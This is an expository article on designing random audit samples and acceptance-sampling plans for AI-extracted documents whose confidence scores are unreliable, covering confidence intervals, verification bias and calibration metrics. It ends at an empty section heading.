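# Sampling plans for auditing large volumes of AI output when the model's confidence is unreliable

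## What an audit sample can and cannot show

Audit sampling means checking a random selection of items from a large body of work in order to judge the rest. Accountants test company ledgers this way, and since the 1940s military buyers and manufacturers have used a related technique to decide whether to accept a shipment. The method now has a new use in checking the output of AI models, which read scanned forms, copy figures out of invoices and assign codes to medical reports in volumes far larger than reviewers could read. An organisation that relies on the results has to decide which of them people should check, how many, and when they can stop.

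Most of these systems attach a confidence score to each output, an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The model may state the score outright, or software may compute it from the probabilities the model gave to each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word). If the scores were accurate probabilities, an office could add them up to estimate the number of errors without checking any outputs. But the scores are often far too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, which includes questions about images, and found all eight overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points. A random sample supports a valid estimate of the error rate whether or not the scores are accurate.

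### From scanned page to released record

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline now in government use in Bangladesh. A model reads a page of a handwritten land register and drafts the digital record. For each field, the software stores the lowest probability the model gave to any token in it. If every field reaches 0.99 and no validation rule raises a warning, a staff member does a quick check, comparing the values with the scan and confirming them with one key. All other pages get a full review, field by field, and a second person approves every record. In a test on index pages from 15 villages absent from the training data, 2,702 pages (53%) met the 0.99 threshold, and 19 of those contained an error.

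Other designs omit the quick check. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), on financial and procurement documents, recommends automating the high-confidence extractions and sending the rest to people. It also argues that a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a visibly missing one.

Munim and colleagues could count their 19 errors because staff had already typed out every test page by hand. An office in daily operation has no such answer key. Suppose an agency's system processes 100,000 documents a month, releases those with high confidence and sends those with low confidence to reviewers:

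| Group | Documents a month | True error rate | Documents with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, released | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
| Low confidence, reviewed | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.9% | 2,900 |

Stated confidence in the high group averages 0.999, which would imply 90 errors, but there are actually 900. The agency can see the document counts and the scores, but it can fill in the last two columns only by paying people to check documents.

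### What counts as an error

An error rate is the share of outputs in a stated population that a careful reviewer would judge wrong. Auditors need to define "wrong" before they draw a sample, because the definition can change the rate substantially. In the Bangladeshi full-record task, the free-text owner details matched the reference exactly on only 31.3% of pages, yet the drafts differed from the reference by about 4% of characters. Many auditors therefore agree beforehand on which differences to ignore. Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026), in *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, put dates and currency amounts into a common format before comparing them, and count a missing or unreadable value as an error.

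An audit's result depends just as much on whether it checks single fields or whole pages. On the index pages, the record number was right 95.0% of the time and the list of plots 90.9%, but the whole page was right only 86.8% of the time. An office that promises correct pages but audits single fields will overestimate how many of its pages are correct.

Fields also tend to fail together, because a faint scan or an odd layout spoils several at once. This clustering inflates the variance of an estimate by a factor called the design effect. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) found design effects between 1.84 and 2.45 on receipts and forms, which means that 1,000 checked fields carry about as much information as 410 to 540 independent ones. The design effect is approximately 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation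 of errors within a cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies this standard approximation to text classification. With ten fields per document, a ρ of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9. The simplest solution is to draw whole documents and count each as right or wrong, as in the agency's table.

Some errors do more harm than others. *MIL-PRF-11264F*, a US military specification, sorts defects into critical, major and minor, and classes those likely to make a product unsafe as critical. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, apply this idea to documents and add a "benign" level. In their scheme, writing 1,250 as 1,350 deserves a heavy penalty, while writing it as 1250 deserves none. They describe their scale as expert judgment and invite users to set their own. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*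 (2026) instead rates an error by how far it stops a reader from noticing and repairing it. That measure deserves weight when nobody reviews the output before release, because only the eventual reader could then catch the mistake. With any of these scales, a separate error rate for each level is safer than one average, in which a drop in typos could hide a rise in wrong amounts.

### What the audit is for

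An audit can estimate an error rate, accept or reject a batch of outputs as a whole, or find and repair errors. These aims require different samples. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) shows that deciding only whether to accept a batch can take up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating its error rate with comparable guarantees, but the auditor does not learn the rate.

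To find and repair many errors quickly, reviewers should look where errors are likely, but an error rate computed from those items will be too high for the whole population. Financial auditors separate this kind of search from sampling. FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a study by Britain's audit regulator of seven large firms, does not count the selection of specific items as sampling. Under the American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, items that the auditor examines in full are not part of the sample, and the auditor adds the misstatements in them to the amount projected from a sample of the remaining items. The agency can likewise review the whole low-confidence group to repair errors and draw a random sample from the released group to estimate its error rate.

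The American standard also warns that an auditor cannot discover omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. In document extraction, a sample of extracted values cannot reveal an invoice line the model skipped or a page the scanner missed. To find those, the auditor has to sample the source documents and check that their items appear in the extracted data.

### Drawing the sample and counting the errors

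Random selection, normally done with a random number generator, gives every output a known chance of inspection. The FRC says that haphazard selection, in which a person picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias, carries a greater risk of bias. In several audits, its inspectors found that teams had recorded haphazard selection as random. A convenient sample of AI output, such as the first 500 documents of the month or everything from one office, has the same weakness. In five of the 15 Bangladeshi test villages, fewer than 99% of the pages above the bar were right, though the figure for all villages together was 99.3%.

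Once the draw is random, probability theory describes how many errors it will contain. Take a batch of N documents, D of them wrong, and a sample of n with no document drawn twice. The number of errors X in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = k) = C(D, k) · C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the sample is a small part of the batch, removing a document hardly changes the mix that remains, and the simpler binomial distribution, with p = D/N, comes close:

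P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Klie and colleagues cite the usual rule of thumb that the binomial approximation is adequate when the sample size n is less than a tenth of the batch size N, and warn that small batches often break it. The hypergeometric variance equals the binomial variance multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1). With 500 documents sampled out of 90,000, this reduces the standard error by a negligible 0.3%. With 300 out of 1,000, it reduces it by 16%, and an auditor who ignores this will inspect more documents than necessary.

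At the agency's true error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 released documents has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no errors. If the rate were 0.1%, as the confidence scores imply, the chance would be 90%. A clean sample of 100 is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

The choice of statistical model also depends on whether the auditor is making a claim about a fixed batch or about the system's future performance. The hypergeometric distribution applies to a fixed batch, and if reviewers check every document in it, no sampling uncertainty remains. A claim about future performance treats the batch itself as a sample. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in validating software that flags cancer recurrence in health records. Reviewers check every patient the software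 flags, so the share of correct flags in that cohort is exact, but the paper still reports an interval for it, as if the cohort came from a wider population. Even that interval holds for next month only if next month's documents resemble this month's.

### The confidence interval

Suppose the agency draws 500 released documents and finds five errors. The estimated error rate is 1%, but another draw could easily have given two errors or nine. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, gives intervals containing the true rate at least 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often read this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the one interval they computed. That reading requires Bayesian methods and an assumption about which rates were plausible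 beforehand.

The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the sample size. For the agency it gives 0.1% to 1.9%. The formula is unreliable for error rates near zero, the range auditors hope to find. If the sample contains no errors, the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is known to be exactly zero. Anglin's simulations of high-accuracy classifiers found that, in samples below 50, nominal 95% Wald intervals sometimes contained the true rate 60% of the time or less.

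The Clopper-Pearson exact interval avoids this. Its upper end is the error rate at which a sample would contain five or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which it would contain five or more only 2.5% of the time. For the agency, the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it needlessly wide and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, while Klie and colleagues accept the extra width as a margin of safety. The exact interval seems the better default when false reassurance is the main worry.

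A small sample cannot rule out a substantial error rate. Vasudevan and Natarajan ran an extraction system over 500 credit card statements and reported its accuracy as 1.00. They listed sampling risk as "eliminated", reasoning that the system reads every statement, but the hand check covered only 20 statements. Even if all 20 were free of errors, the exact confidence interval for the error rate across the 500 would extend to about 16%, or about 80 statements with an error. The accuracy may well be high, since the statements came from one issuer and largely followed one template, but 20 checks cannot establish that.

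### Verification bias

By default, the agency's pipeline sends all 10,000 low-confidence documents to reviewers and releases the rest unchecked. Reviewers find and repair 2,000 of the 2,900 errors, and the other 900 wrong documents go out. The agency cannot work out its overall error rate from this review alone. If it treats the reviewed documents as typical, it reports a rate of 20%, and if it assumes the unchecked ones are fine, it reports 2%. The confidence score also seems to have flagged every error, because the agency has only checked documents with low scores, but it flagged only 69% of them.

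Statisticians call this verification bias. It occurs when a test's result determines who gets the definitive check and the analyst then treats the checked cases as if they were everyone. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 for medical tests, where the problem is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found the bias in 54% of them.

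Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented case in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan and 400 have a normal one. Biopsies find cancer in 50 of the 75 patients tested in the abnormal group and 5 of the 40 tested in the normal group. Among biopsied patients, the scan therefore detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group, which gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected detection rate is 67 of 117, or 57%.

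*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) states that the correction assumes the missing results are "missing at random", meaning that within each group, the chance of being checked does not depend on the truth. This assumption can easily fail, because patients who have a biopsy despite a normal scan often have other symptoms. It would also fail for the agency if it checked only released documents that drew complaints. A random draw makes the assumption true by design. Tang and colleagues use this in their method, which reviews everything the software flags and a random sample of the rest.

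Without such a draw, the checked documents put only wide limits on the overall error rate. Choi and colleagues derive these limits for the case where nothing is known about the unchecked outputs. The agency's overall error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if every released document is right, to 92%, if every one is wrong. The upper figure seems implausible, but mainly because we trust the confidence scores, which the audit should test.

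In a random sample of 500 released documents, each document represents 180, so five errors suggest 900 among all released documents and 2,900 overall. The estimate is still fragile because it depends on so few errors. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the biopsied patients raises the corrected figure from 77% to 87%. For the agency, the exact interval around five errors in 500 corresponds to about 290 to 2,090 wrong documents released, so its reviewers are catching between 49% and 87% of all errors. Only checking more released documents would narrow that range.

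## Checking whether the confidence scores carry any information

Confidence scores can be calibrated without ranking documents by risk, and vice versa. The agency's released documents contain ten times as many errors as their scores imply, but its low-confidence documents are wrong 20 times as often as its high-confidence ones, so the scores still separate riskier documents from safer ones.

An office can test for both with a random audit sample. It records the score of each sampled output, has a reviewer mark the output right or wrong, and compares the scores with the reviewer's marks. The reviewer should not see the score, because seeing 0.99 beside a value can make the reviewer check it less carefully.

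### Measuring calibration and ranking

A calibrated score agrees with observed accuracy: of the outputs with a score of 0.9, nine in ten are right. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the sampled outputs into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of right outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |a_b − c_b|

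Here n is the sample size, n_b the number of outputs in bin b, a_b their accuracy and c_b their mean score. A value of zero means perfect calibration, and 0.1 means that scores and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared difference between each score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (c_i − z_i)²

The Brier score is the average of (c_i − z_i)² over all outputs, where c_i is the confidence score of output i, and z_i is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. As a benchmark, a system with accuracy p that gave every output a confidence score of p would have a Brier score of p(1 − p).

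The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores rank right outputs above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged.

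Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs from each of two invented models and find that both got 80 right:

| Model | Score | Outputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| A | 0.95 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| B | 0.82 | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| B | 0.78 | 50 | 39 | 11 |

All of Model A's scores fall in the top bin, where the mean score is 0.978 and the accuracy 0.80, so its ECE is 0.178. Its Brier score is 0.182, nearly all of it from the 20 wrong outputs. For the AUROC, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a right output with a wrong one. The right output has the higher score in 68 × 18 = 1,224 pairs, and the two tie in 68 × 2 + 12 × 18 = 352. The AUROC is therefore (1,224 + 176) / 1,600, or 0.875. The same steps for Model B complete the comparison:

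| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.178 | 0.182 | 0.875 |
| B | 0 | 0.160 | 0.531 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but its confidence scores are almost useless for choosing which outputs to review. If reviewers check each model's 30 lowest-confidence outputs, they will find 18 of Model A's 20 errors but only six or seven of Model B's. Model B's Brier score is also no better than the 0.16 it would get by giving every output a confidence of 0.80.

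An auditor can easily correct Model A's scores by recalibration, which replaces each score with the accuracy the reviewers observed, so 0.99 becomes 0.97 and 0.95 becomes 0.40. This brings the ECE close to zero and lowers the Brier score to 0.091. The AUROC stays at 0.875 because the order of the scores doesn't change. Recalibration cannot help Model B, because its two groups hardly differ in accuracy. The auditor should check the new scores on fresh outputs, since they were set to match the old sample.

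All three measures are uncertain in small samples, and the ECE is also biased upward. Even if a score is perfectly calibrated, a bin of 20 outputs with a true accuracy of 80% will show a gap of about seven points on average by chance. The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on how many errors the sample contains. A random sample of 500 from all the agency's documents would include only about 15 errors, which would give the AUROC a margin of error of about 0.12 either way.

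Verification bias can distort the AUROC too. Suppose the agency pools its 10,000 reviewed low-confidence documents with the 500 it sampled from the released ones, without weighting them. The AUROC of its split into high and low confidence is then 0.53, which makes the score look worthless. If the agency weights the sampled documents to represent all the released ones, the AUROC is 0.80.

### Stated confidence in recent models

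The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Choi and colleagues had each model attach a whole number from 1 to 100 to its answers on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro. Higher numbers usually went with higher accuracy, but several models were strongly overconfident. On the image benchmark MMMU-Pro, even the best-calibrated of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5, overstated its accuracy by 10.1 points and had an ECE of 0.108. The ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the model with the 59.6-point gap had an ECE of at least 0.596.

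Overconfidence is common but not universal. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and sexes. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, and DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Three texts are too few to establish how common this is, but the results show that an office cannot assume the size or even the direction of its system's bias and has to measure it on its own documents.

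Confidence is especially misleading when no correct answer is available. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this on CaseHOLD, a benchmark built from American court opinions. Each item quotes a passage that cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements gives that case's holding (what the court decided). Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar wrong one in 31% of items and added the option "none of these". In a pilot on 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna chose a wrong holding 60% of the time when the correct one was missing, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. GPT-6 Luna's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models, a new type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of text.

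Even so, Luna's scores carried some information. Treating answers with a stated confidence below 0.90 as abstentions cut Luna's wrong picks about as much as letting a decision model veto answers. But Demir points out that an office needs labelled data to find such a threshold. The same problem arises in document extraction when a form lacks the requested field. *Beyond Logprobs* reports that a model told to fill in each field tends to invent plausible values for missing ones, so an audit sample should include fields that are blank in the source.

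### What stated confidence tracks

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests a reason why stated confidence is such a weak guide. In the first phase of the experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. The prompt did not mention the second phase, in which the model saw its answer again and had to either commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or abstain and reply "I don't know". Kumaran could then test how well the first-phase confidence predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model later committed to it.

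In four models that answer without a reasoning step, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68 across two benchmarks. The probability the model assigned to the token for its chosen option, after recalibration, did better at 0.62 to 0.80. Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers, so its stated confidence could not be used to rank them.

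Stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness. When models chose from a scale of ten verbal labels, the AUROC was a median of 0.13 higher for commitment than for correctness. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02.

This gap alone does not prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Confidence could be a noisy estimate of correctness and still predict abstention well if the model abstains whenever its confidence is low. To separate the two explanations, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about whether it is right, which seems reasonable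 here because token probabilities were the best available predictor of correctness. Kumaran also found that shifting Gemma 4's internal activity along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

Asking the model whether it stands by its answer is therefore a poor substitute for checking it. In the same eight tests, abstention was only 3 to 22 percentage points more frequent after wrong answers than after right ones.

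In models that reason before answering, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran's explanation is that uncertainty in these models is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many deployed models.

### Other signals for document extraction

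*Beyond Logprobs* compares several signals on the same task. GPT-4o extracted 267 fields from invoices and got 73.4% of them right:

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |
| Classifier combining 40 signals | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
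| The same classifier, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 | 0.094 |

Giving every field a constant score of 0.734 would have produced a Brier score of 0.195, better than either token probabilities or stated confidence. The test included only about 71 wrong fields, so the differences in AUROC among the first three signals could be due to chance, but the classifier's lead is too large for that. Recalibration cut the ECE by 83% and barely changed the AUROC, similar to the result for Model A.

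The usefulness of token probabilities depends heavily on how an auditor combines them. In the Bangladeshi land records, Munim and colleagues found that the lowest token probability in a field had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. On the index pages, the probability of the first token alone had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.64, because a misread digit is often not the first one. They note that ConfBench, another 2026 test of document extraction, found the first token more informative than the mean over all tokens. The mean did nearly as well as the minimum on the index pages, with an AUROC of 0.927, but only 0.705 on the invoices. One possible reason is that the Bangladeshi model had trained on about 130,000 pages of the same kind, whereas GPT-4o was a general-purpose model. An office with access to token probabilities should try several ways of combining them on its own audit sample.

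Agreement between repeated runs is a popular alternative because it works with any model, but it detects only errors that vary from run to run. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested it at the Singapore bank OCBC on three sets of invoices and order forms, with two models. Agreement among five runs had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73, and it beat stated confidence in only two of the six settings, at five times the cost. They attribute this to the many extraction errors that are systematic, meaning the model returns the same wrong value every time.

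*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) offers indirect support. When Okutomi slightly altered the inputs to three open models, their internal states shifted about as much on questions that GPT-4.1-mini had answered confidently but wrongly as on those it had answered confidently and correctly. The evidence is weak because GPT-4.1-mini, which made the errors, was not one of the three models.

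A second model can catch some of the errors that a single model repeats. In Demir's main experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. Accepting its answer only when a decision model chose the same option reduced this to 9.4%, at an extra cost of about 1%. However, the share of items that went to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Both models picked the same wrong holding in the remaining 9.4% of items, so agreement does not prove that an answer is correct.

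The best results in extraction came from comparing the output with the page. Jin and colleagues used optical character recognition (OCR), conventional software that turns an image into text, to look for the extracted value on the page. They also checked whether the value was where similar documents usually have it, and whether it passed simple rules, such as net amount plus tax equalling the total. A classifier trained on these checks had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 or slightly more in all six settings. Adding a second model changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 from the better single-model result. In *Beyond Logprobs*, a classifier using mainly OCR signals reached 0.896, slightly above the 0.880 of one that used token statistics. This makes sense if many errors come from faint print or confusing layouts, which a model can misread with high confidence.

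These classifiers need labelled outputs for training, and they can fail on unfamiliar documents. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained one on token probabilities, OCR checks and the internal states of a small model that locates each extracted value on the page. It predicted whether a value was right with an AUROC of 0.94 on documents like those in its training data, but the AUROC fell to 0.61 and 0.78 on two unfamiliar types of form. The classifier in *Beyond Logprobs* transferred better. It had an AUROC of 0.858 when applied to receipts after training on invoices, but its ECE on receipts was 0.237 until the author recalibrated it.

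Repairing such a classifier may not take many labels. Harikrishnan and colleagues also predicted whether the system had found the right place on the page. With about 120 labelled fields from the new type of form, the AUROC for this task rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on one type and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. That result does not include a similar recovery for the values themselves, so an office should check for one before relying on it.

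A useless system can also have good summary figures. In one of their tests, the locating model found the right place for only 1.9% of fields. The classifier correctly gave nearly every field a low score, and so achieved an AUROC of 0.98 and an ECE of 0.006. At a threshold of 0.80, it would have accepted 1% of the fields. An auditor should therefore report, alongside the three measures, how many outputs score above a proposed threshold and how many of those are right.

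### Choosing how to use the score

If the score is calibrated, an office can estimate the overall error rate from its average and use individual scores to plan its review. But an ECE of 0.034, which is low by current standards, is still more than three times the error an office can tolerate if it wants released documents to be 99% right. The office should therefore measure the error rate among high-scoring outputs directly, by continuing to check a random sample of them. If the score is calibrated but does not rank correct outputs above wrong ones, as with Model B, reviewers cannot use it to find the errors and should check outputs at random.

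If the score is useful only for ranking outputs, the office should use the order and ignore the values. It can group the outputs by score, send the lowest-scoring groups to reviewers and estimate the error rate of each remaining group from random checks. Choi and colleagues tested this approach in simulated audits. To check how well the score ranks outputs, the office can measure the share of all errors that falls in the lowest-scoring fifth. This share is about 60% for Model A but 22% for Model B, close to the 20% expected in a random fifth. With enough labelled outputs, the office can also recalibrate the score, but a threshold for release still needs its own guarantee.

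If the score is not calibrated and does not rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct, the office should not use it in any decision, including which outputs to release. It should draw a random sample from all the outputs as a single population. It can also look for a better signal, starting with checks against the page, and test that signal in the same way. Until a signal passes, the office can review everything or use the random sample to accept or reject each batch as a whole.

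## Deciding how many outputs to inspect in a batch

Acceptance sampling means accepting or rejecting a whole batch based on a random sample. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed it in the 1920s for telephone equipment. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) sought the plan that needs the least inspection while limiting the chance of accepting a bad batch. The Second World War spread the method, and *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces how plans for wartime material, many of them from Bell engineers, grew into an American military standard.

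### The two requirements

A single sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Reviewers inspect n randomly chosen outputs, and the office accepts the batch if they find no more than c errors.

To choose n and c, the office has to settle four figures. The acceptable rate p_a is an error rate at which a batch should nearly always pass, and the rejectable rate p_r is a higher one at which it should nearly always fail. The producer's risk α is the largest tolerable probability of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate. The consumer's risk β is the largest tolerable probability of accepting a batch at the rejectable rate. The plan must then satisfy two inequalities, in which X is the number of errors in the sample:

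P(X ≤ c; n, p_a) ≥ 1 − α

P(X ≤ c; n, p_r) ≤ β

X follows the hypergeometric distribution, or approximately the binomial if the batch is large. Batches with error rates between p_a and p_r may be accepted or rejected. The office should therefore set p_r at the lowest error rate that would do real harm. If it sets p_r higher to inspect fewer outputs, it will accept many harmful batches.

### Allowing no errors

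The simplest plan sets c to zero and ignores the producer's risk. A batch at the rejectable rate passes only if all n inspected outputs are right, which has a probability of (1 − p_r)^n. Setting this to β or less gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p_r)

At a consumer's risk of 5%, the office needs 299 clean documents to rule out an error rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. The rule of three, 3/p_r, approximates the formula. A better statistical test would not reduce these numbers much. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which studies laser sensors that detect objects, shows that the formula gives the lower bound on sample size for any test that works whatever the distribution of failures and in which fewer failures never weaken the evidence.

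*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) applies this kind of plan to records of AI agents attempting benchmark tasks. To rule out a flaw that affects 5% of the records, a reviewer who never misses the flaw must read about 59 records without finding it, while a reviewer who misses it half the time must read about 119.

Zero-error plans often reject good batches. With n = 299, a batch with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rejectable rate, fails 26% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a batch would need fewer than one error in about 5,800 documents. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* attributes many zero-error plans to the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect batch. An office can allow three errors and keep the consumer's risk at 5% if it inspects 773 documents instead of 299. A batch with a 0.1%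 error rate then passes 99% of the time.

### Allowing a few errors

If the office wants to control both risks, it can find the smallest plan by a simple search, which Klie and colleagues take from work of the 1960s and 1970s:

1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the largest n at which a batch at the acceptable rate still passes often enough.
3. Find the smallest n at which a batch at the rejectable rate passes rarely enough.
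4. If the smallest n is no larger than the largest, use the smallest. Otherwise, add one to c and repeat.

Suppose the acceptable rate is 1%, the rejectable rate 5%, the producer's risk 5% and the consumer's risk 10%. The binomial distribution gives these values:

| Errors allowed (c) | Largest n that protects good batches | Smallest n that stops bad batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
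| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

No sample size meets both requirements if only two or fewer errors are allowed. If three are allowed, any sample size from 132 to 137 does, so the plan is to inspect 132 documents and accept the batch if no more than three are wrong. The actual risks are 4.4% for the producer and 9.9% for the consumer.

These two risks describe the plan at only two error rates. The operating characteristic curve gives the probability of acceptance at every rate. Here are some points on the curves of the two plans:

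| True error rate | Accepted with n = 299, c = 0 | Accepted with n = 132, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 96% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 73% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 10% |

The agency's 90,000 released documents, which have a true error rate of 1%, would almost certainly pass the plan with n = 132 and fail the one with n = 299. Both verdicts are valid because the plans test for different rates. Readers therefore learn very little from "the batch passed its audit" unless the office also publishes the rejectable rate and the consumer's risk.

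### Why "check 10%" is not a plan

Many offices fix the sample as a percentage of the batch, which makes the test lenient for small batches and strict for large ones. *Statistical Quality Control* shows this with a 10% sample and a 4% error rate, where a single error in the sample fails the batch. A batch of 50 passes 81% of the time, a batch of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time.

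Protection depends mainly on the absolute size of the sample. With no errors allowed, ruling out a 1% error rate at a 5% risk takes these samples, calculated from the hypergeometric distribution:

| Documents in the batch | Sample needed | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 90,000 | 298 | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

The sample size levels off because drawing documents from a large batch hardly changes the mix that remains. It also levels off in some regulators' plans. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) finds that, under the European rules for measuring instruments, the smallest zero-error sample stops growing at 42 once a batch reaches 3,064 instruments.

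A 10% sample would require the agency to check 9,000 documents a month, about 30 times as many as it needs to rule out a 1% error rate. But 10% is too small a sample for an office with a batch of 1,000, because if 1% of the documents are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 35% chance of including none of them.

Larger batches reduce the total number of documents to inspect. Splitting the agency's month into 90 batches of 1,000 would raise the total sample from 298 to 23,220. But the plan tests only the average error rate of the batch, so it can miss a high error rate in a small group of documents. If 900 of the 90,000 documents use a new form and the system gets half of them wrong but all the others right, the overall error rate is 0.5%, and the plan with n = 132 will accept the batch 99.5% of the time.

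Dodge and Romig advised against combining material that is likely to differ in quality. The quality of AI output can vary widely within one job. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested a system that extracts 28 kinds of social information, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement on individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. A sensible batch contains one type of document, processed by one version of the model with one prompt.

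### The limits in published standards

In acceptance sampling standards, the acceptable rate corresponds to the acceptance quality limit (AQL) and the rejectable rate to the lot tolerance per cent defective (LTPD), where "lot" means a batch. An office that takes a plan from a published table needs to know which of the two the table uses.

The international standard ISO 2859-1 indexes its sampling plans by acceptance quality limit (AQL). *Partially specified prior* (2008) quotes one of them: for a batch of 3,200 and an AQL of 0.10%, inspect 125 items and allow no defects. A batch with a 1% error rate, ten times the AQL, still passes this plan about 28% of the time, and the rate has to reach 1.8% before the plan rejects nine batches in ten. An office therefore can't assume that a batch that passes has at most 0.1% errors.

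*Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) examines sampling plans based on an acceptance quality limit (AQL) for batches of 1,200. If a sample contains the maximum number of defects allowed, the probability that the accepted batch is worse than the AQL can be close to 1, especially with the small samples that the sampling standard prescribes for high AQLs. This test is strict because it counts even a batch just above the AQL as bad, and the standard also tightens inspection after repeated rejections. Still, an office that mainly wants to keep bad batches out should choose its plan by the defect rate it considers rejectable.

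### Checking rejected batches in full

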